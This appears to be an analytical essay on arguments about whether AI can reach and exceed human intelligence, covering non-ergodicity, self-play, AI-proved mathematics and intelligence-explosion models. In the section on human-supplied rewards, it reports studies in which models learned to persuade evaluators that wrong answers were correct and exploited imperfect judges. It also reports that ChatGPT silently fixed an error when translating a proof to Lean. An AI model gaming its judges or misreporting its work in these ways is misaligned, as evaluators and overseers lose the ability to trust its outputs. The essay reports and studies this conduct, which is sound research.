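Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their third premise on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. They define a complex system as one whose parts depend on one another and on their surroundings, and which keeps evolving and never settles into equilibrium. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as taking all possible cases together. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is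 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a typical player, who wins 50 times and loses 50 times, ends up with 52 pence.

They argue that a similar gap undermines machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. That average reliably estimates its error on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. In human life the distribution keeps changing, so a good record on past data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. In a conversation, for instance, the speakers' intentions shift and each remark changes the context for the next.

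There is no guarantee, but a model can work without one. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone who knows the two multipliers can work out what happens to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are not so simple. If so, non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model, and they need another reason why minds cannot be modelled.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the common argument that the brain is a physical system and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and a description of everything that acts on the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks physics guarantees AGI. But they accept that a computer could calculate a complex system's behaviour given the right equations and measurements,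 and deny only that anyone can get them. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. People cannot do so either, and a perfect simulation of a person would presumably cope as well as that person does.

### Rapaport's two replies

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, first asks why a machine would need an accurate model of the brain. He distinguishes *simulating* an ability, or producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from *emulating* it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. AGI requires at most simulation, and it doesn't have to match any particular person, since human abilities vary and a machine only has to get within their range.

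Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly demand perfection where people manage without it. For example, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas he would compare the number of serious accidents with that of human drivers. He thinks an incomplete model may even be more useful than a complete one, since a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas in the balloon would never have time to fly it. Landgrebe and Smith say they reject other routes to AGI, but Rapaport thinks they do so by equating the brain with intelligence, when it is an open question whether intelligence needs a brain.

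His second reply is that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved their claim of impossibility. They say they mean mathematical impossibility, and compare their claim with Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved this by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, which shows at most that *known* mathematical methods cannot model complex systems. It leaves open whether mathematicians will discover methods that can. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith thinks overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport responds that nobody in a society of hunter-gatherers could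 have imagined calculus either.

The closest thing to a proof he finds is a claim that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". He argues that even if this makes such systems intractable in general, some of them may still be possible to model, just as programs solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem. Weather forecasts also go wrong quickly, but they are useful for several days, and forecasters keep correcting them with new observations. A driver likewise watches the road and adjusts instead of predicting the whole journey in advance.

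Rapaport thinks that language models do not really understand what they write, and that AGI will probably need other methods as well. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith show at best that statistical learning alone will not be enough.

### How brains cope

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which they say models cannot do. They call this ability intelligence and, as strict materialists, regard it as physical. Evolution produced it without a mathematical model of a mind, and children develop it from limited experience of a changing world, so a changing world does not make it impossible to learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith still have to explain why an artificial network could not do the same. A network is a mathematical model and a brain is not, but they have not shown that this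 difference limits what a network can do.

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's more specific claims are easier to check. In a passage from their first edition quoted by Rapaport, they considered it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they still make mistakes. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests with continually renewed, unseen material would show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text missing from their training data. But they reported that leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark that uses private code, when it first appeared. The models had scored above 70% on an older benchmark whose solutions had partly leaked into their training data. Harder tasks explain some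 of the drop, and solving 23% of tasks on unfamiliar code is far from complete failure. Landgrebe and Smith conceded that models are still improving on tests that resist such leaks, and that flaws in benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible.

Even if every model of a complex system were inaccurate, Landgrebe and Smith's argument would not show that machines must remain below people. People make mistakes about complex systems too, so a machine would only have to make fewer or less serious ones. Stockfish is poor evidence that machines can do this, because chess has fixed rules. Waymo's safety figures are better evidence, because nobody can predict exactly what other people in traffic will do. But the trouble Waymo's cars had during the San Francisco power cut is the kind of failure Landgrebe and Smith would expect from a machine that learns from past data.

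## Whether a system trained on human work can exceed it

A machine trained on past data learns mostly from people, who wrote the text, played the games and labelled the pictures. This suggests that it can approach human ability but not exceed it, since a copy seems unable to improve on the original.

In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing discussed her remark in 1950 as one of the main objections to thinking machines, and replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Mathematicians, for example, are still working out what follows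 from the short list of axioms for arithmetic.

Since developers now train models on examples instead of giving them orders, the objection has taken a new form:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting what people did.
2. A model that predicted people perfectly would do as well as they do, mistakes included.
3. Therefore such a model can at best equal people.

Even a perfect imitator could outdo every individual in breadth, by answering medical questions like the best physician and legal questions like the best lawyer. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which the author never had to do. Nobody has trained a model to factor large numbers this way,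 so the example shows only that learning from human text does not, in principle, limit a model to human ability. The objection that a model cannot exceed the people it copies is more plausible for a single skill, such as chess, where those people are all trying to do the same thing.

### Combining many people's judgement

Suppose 11 chess players each find the best move 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, a majority will choose the best move about 92% of the time, so the group plays better than any of its members. If they all learned from the same faulty book and make mistakes in the same positions, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting makes the result worse if their mistakes are independent but each player finds the best move only 40% of the time, because a majority then finds it only about 25% of the time.

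A model that imitates many players can work as a kind of vote among them. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network on online chess games between players rated below a chosen limit. The network assigned a probability to each possible next move. Before choosing a move, the program raised each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the network gives the best move 40% and six poor moves 10% each, then at *T* = 1 the program plays the best move 40% of the time, as the people did. At *T* = 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and as *T* approaches zero it almost always does.

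At a very low temperature, the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at a level of about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage can expect to score about 95% of the points. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the stronger players' games, which left fewer scattered mistakes to cancel out. Pooling also fails when most players overlook the same move, because a program that always picks their most common choice will miss it too.

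### Search and self-play

To find moves that people overlook, a program needs a source of information other than people. In Go, the rules provide one, because they determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, started with random play and never saw a human game. It learned as follows:

1. A neural network looked at a position and produced a probability *p* for every move, along with an estimate *v* of who would win.
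2. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 continuations, guided by the network. This search gave a better set of probabilities, π.
3. The program played whole games against itself, choosing its moves by π. It recorded the result, *z*, as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The training program adjusted the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty for large parameters. This moved *v* towards the actual result and *p* towards the moves that the search preferred.
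5. The improved network guided the next round of searches.

AlphaGo Zero's search found better moves than its network's first guess. The network learned to guess those moves, so the next search started from a higher level. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. Closer imitation of people therefore did not mean greater skill at Go, contrary to the objection's premise.

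Self-play does not remove every weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and normally beats professionals. He used a strategy that other researchers had found by training a program to exploit KataGo. Self-play also needs exact rules and a clear result, which physicians and novelists don't have in their work.

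### Rewards for answers that can be checked

In reinforcement learning, a mathematics problem with a known answer works much like a game, because a program can check whether a language model got it right. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason AI has progressed faster in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, than in messier fields.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only helps it use those it already has. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original "base" models overtook them when *k* was large.

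An invented example shows how training can help a model that gets one attempt per problem but hurt one that gets many. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 72 on average and the base model solves one. With 256 attempts, the trained model solves 80, but the base model solves about 92, because 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ is about 0.92. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that it limited what they could solve. They found that a model could gain new patterns of reasoning by learning from the output of a stronger model, but this requires a stronger model to exist already.

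Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion a month later, in a paper on "prolonged" reinforcement learning, or ProRL. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Training helped most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, in this case by using a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. Moving from easy problems to hard ones could help because a model that never solves a hard problem earns no reward to learn from.

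The two sides may disagree less about what training does than about what counts as a new ability. Language models give almost every string of text some probability, so a base model could produce almost any proof given enough attempts, but the number needed may be impractically large. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would complete the proof once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. If training raises the chance to 99% per step, the model completes the proof in about 37% of attempts. Training has then made the proof possible to obtain in practice, although one could still say that it only brought out steps the model could already take.

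### Open problems in mathematics

If a model solves a problem that no person has solved, it cannot have copied the solution. But it can be hard to tell whether anyone has already solved a problem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of any solution.

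Bloom later helped the research organisation Epoch AI set a stricter test. He chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, all of them open in August 2026. To solve one, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step. The models had no internet access, only a collection of papers dated up to 2022 and some mathematical software. Each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, disproving one conjecture with a counterexample and proving another. Four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

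These results are good evidence that AI can go beyond what people have already worked out, because Epoch controlled what the models could look up and automatically checked the proofs. They are also evidence that such successes were rare, at least on a budget that had to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can add a lot of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems. The proof seems to meet Lovelace's standard for a machine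 originating something.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's larger claims

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. The model's proof implies that it can, if a smooth force acts on the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

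This is a less controlled test of originality than Epoch's. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and had used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, for some of their drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. There is no evidence that the model copied a finished proof, though some of its ideas may have come from people who had not published them.

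Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Lean version supports the theorem but does not verify the 166-page paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the difference with an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate it into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof of the same statement. In the Navier–Stokes case, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, not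 that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that a single agent produced nearly all of the results in response to a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the claim about a single agent and prompt as unverified until others can use the model.

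The manuscripts vary in quality. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make its success rate much easier to judge.

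Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the problems were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more than answer people's questions. But solving such a problem would also be less impressive, since perhaps nobody had tried to solve it before.

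Later in October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists did not claim to understand fully. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On that view, the model contributed persistence and labour more than a new idea, but it still completed a proof that people had not.

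### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked of the famous results came from a person and a model working together. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers that Koellner used as an example. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. They had confirmed four things:

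- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had run the code without errors.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Alpöge chose the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and that his own summary of its part of the argument might make no sense, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. So a model trained largely on human work surpassed an expert on his own project, though he had pointed it in the right direction. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December the Clay Institute had not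 decided whether to award him the prize.

A system trained on human work can therefore exceed it, at least in mathematics. All these models depend on what people discovered first, but Balaban and Alpöge also learned mathematics from other people. Turing made the same point in 1950 in reply to Lovelace, when he asked who could be certain that their original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

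### Where people supply the score

The proof checker Lean can reject a false proof even if every mathematician believes it. No comparable checker exists for essays, legal advice or company strategy, so developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer, or train a second model to predict those preferences. The model's limit then depends on how well people can recognise good work, and they can usually recognise better work than they can produce. For example, diners who cannot cook can tell a good soup from a bad one, and a cook who learns only from their judgments may come to cook better than any of them.

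But a model can also learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, shoppers tended to favour stockings on the right without realising it. A model trained on such shoppers' choices would learn to put its product on the right, and the shoppers could not warn the developers about a bias they were unaware of. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in models that answered questions about long texts or wrote computer programs. Training on rewards based on human preferences made the models no better at these tasks, but it made them better at convincing people that their answers were correct. Evaluators, who had only a few minutes per answer, accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24% for the texts and 18% for the programs.

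Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a model is trained against an imperfect judge. They used one model in place of human judges, trained a second to predict the first's scores, and trained a third to score highly with the second. The third model's score from the second kept rising, but its score from the first rose and then fell. The first model's score roughly followed *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* measures how far the third model had moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the models. More accurate judges postpone the fall, so people who want a model to exceed them in fields where its training depends on human judgement need help to judge better. They can give evaluators more time, have another model point out errors, or wait for results, such as whether a patient recovers. Results can correct a judge's prejudices, but they may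 take years to arrive and depend partly on luck.

Mathematics has the same problem when proofs are judged on more than correctness. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Developers cannot use Lean to reward a model for helping mathematicians understand a proof. They would have to ask mathematicians which explanations they prefer, and risk rewarding ones that only seem clear, or test whether readers can solve a related problem afterwards.

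## The general argument that machines will surpass people

A machine that outdoes people at Go or at proving theorems may still trail them at everything else. The best-known argument that machines will surpass people at intellectual work in general relies on one skill, designing machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind.

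His argument begins with the first such machine already built. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, which would make people's limited self-knowledge an obstacle. Machine learning, which doesn't require that understanding, has since weakened his assumption.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the earlier steps and states the whole argument in three premises:

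1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows for slow progress. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets Searle's argument aside. At first, he also assumes that a single scale can measure intelligence.

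### The brain as proof of possibility

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts obey physical laws. If people can simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its typical behaviour, the simulation will be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

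Penrose holds that no computer can reproduce what the brain does, but Chalmers notes that this does not defeat the argument, because the artificial system need not be a computer. To defeat it, an opponent has to hold that something non-physical helps to control behaviour and that nobody could recreate it. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim. The brain is therefore good evidence that a physical system weighing about 1.4 kilograms and running on about 20 watts can have human-level intelligence.

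The human brain is stronger evidence that a machine could match human intelligence than that people will manage to build one. In 1986 biologists published an almost complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of a roundworm, *C. elegans*, and decades later nobody had derived all of the worm's behaviour from it. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also omits much of the information about how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

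The appeal to evolution has a subtler weakness, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. Intelligence evolved on Earth, but that does not show that it was likely to. Even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion, the inhabitants of that planet will look back on a history in which it evolved, because nobody on the other planets is there to notice that it didn't. Octopuses and crows evolved some sophisticated problem-solving separately from the ancestors of humans, which suggests that those steps took little luck, but only the human lineage went on to develop mathematics.

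Language models now support the first premise more directly. They acquired many abilities that people had thought required a human mind, even though their developers did not copy a brain or repeat evolution.

### Extending the method

Whether the second premise is true depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original.

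Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can enlarge the network, train it for longer or improve the learning algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a tenfold increase in training computation goes with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. That is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The relation has held across many orders of magnitude, so the method can be extended a long way. However, each further gain of 15 points takes ten times as much computation as the last, so extending it is harder than "easily" suggests. Better algorithms partly offset this growth. By one estimate, they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year.

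Progress could still stop at the human level if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit. A brain has to grow from a single cell and run on the energy from a few meals a day, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. In Go, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players without stalling at their level.

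### Speed, memory and copying

Even machines no cleverer than people might accomplish more, because computers have some large physical advantages.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times | Nearly 2 billion cycles on an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres per second along nerve fibres | About 200 million metres per second along optical fibres |
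| Short-term memory | About four unrelated items | Hundreds of thousands of words in a language model's input |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one H100 |

The figures for steps per second exaggerate the difference between computers and brains. A person can recognise a face in half a second. A neuron can fire about 100 times in that period, so the brain must do this in roughly 100 successive steps. It can because billions of neurons work at once. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, though he also took figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ seriously. One H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If his central estimate is right, software has been the main obstacle for years.

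Copying is a clearer advantage. A medical student needs years to learn what her professor knows, partly because people communicate slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. At that rate, dictating a network's trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 13,000 years. A 400-gigabit link in a data centre transmits them in 40 seconds. Copies can also learn together. During training, each copy works out corrections from different data, and the training program averages the corrections and applies the result to every copy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026.

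A machine as able as a good engineer and 50 times as fast could do a year's desk work in about a week, and its owner could run thousands of copies. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and speed cannot replace every kind of ability. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight. Chalmers likewise does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

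Work that can't be done at a desk is harder to speed up. In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody can find out whether a drug slows ageing just by thinking about it, and a trial in people may take years. A faster researcher could choose better trials and run more of them at once, but each would still take as long as before. The length of trials therefore limits how fast machines could outdo people at medicine, but it slows human researchers too.

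### Surpassing people without an explosion

Stockfish surpassed every human chess player without designing its own successors. People improved the program and built faster computers. The same could happen with general ability, because the first two premises require only that human researchers keep extending a method that works. Only the third premise, about how far and how fast machines go beyond people, requires them to become better designers. Someone can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still expect machines to surpass people.

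Chalmers supports the third premise with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people create a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can create one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as people. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

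Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Turing, who he says was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. This is weak evidence, since Turing built on the work of other mathematicians, and engineers such as Konrad Zuse developed computers independently. François Chollet argued in 2017 that such achievements depend much more on the surrounding civilisation than on one brain. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and these lead to more discoveries, yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly steady while the number of scientists grew exponentially. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer chips, reporting in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many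 researchers as in the early 1970s.

These examples make a runaway process less likely but do not rule it out. The number of human researchers grows slowly, while a company can add AI researchers as quickly as it can find chips to run them on. Chalmers adds that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

Faster computers could in theory also speed up the design of even faster ones. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and human-level AI running on those computers does the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits rule this out. Manufacturing would slow the process much sooner, since making an advanced chip takes about three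 months however fast its designers think.

### How strong the feedback is

The economic model of Cunningham and colleagues replaces the proportionality thesis with quantities that researchers can try to measure. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level, so doubling the efficiency halves the computation. Efficiency can affect its own growth in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps with the search. If the number of human researchers and the supply of computation stay fixed, progress accelerates when

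*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where

- *a* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency directly speeds up further improvements;
- *b* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in AI capability speeds them up;
- *c* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency increases AI capability.

As an invented example, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the sum is 0.9, and efficiency keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. If *b* is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.2 and the percentage rate rises. In this model, the sum could be less than 1 even if machines did all the research. An explosion therefore need not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

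Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures to estimate whether AI has crossed the threshold at which its progress would sustain its own acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both about tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. Given the relation between computation and scores on the Epoch index, AI would reach the threshold if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Crossing the threshold over that period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

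The shortfall is probably larger than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and researchers' own work is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each extra point appears to be increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the recent past than about the next few years.

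Bottlenecks could also interrupt an acceleration that had already begun. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computation used by that process, total efficiency would only double. Shortages of data, or of computation for experiments, could have a similar effect. A similar bottleneck has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint on programming as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

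Cunningham and colleagues also think that an acceleration may be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Chalmers described the same possibility in 2010, when he restated his argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. One ability, such as programming, might keep amplifying itself, while others, such as diplomacy, might improve little because they hardly depend on it.

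### Evidence from AI research

Recursive self-improvement usually means a process in which AI repeatedly improves AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvements from one round have to increase the capacity to make further improvements, so AI helping with research is not enough. The paper adds that the process does not require one program to rewrite itself.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least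 does large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based the index on its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work.

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If the quarter of tasks that Claude leads are quick or unimportant, progress may have changed little. Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

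Surveys of staff depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

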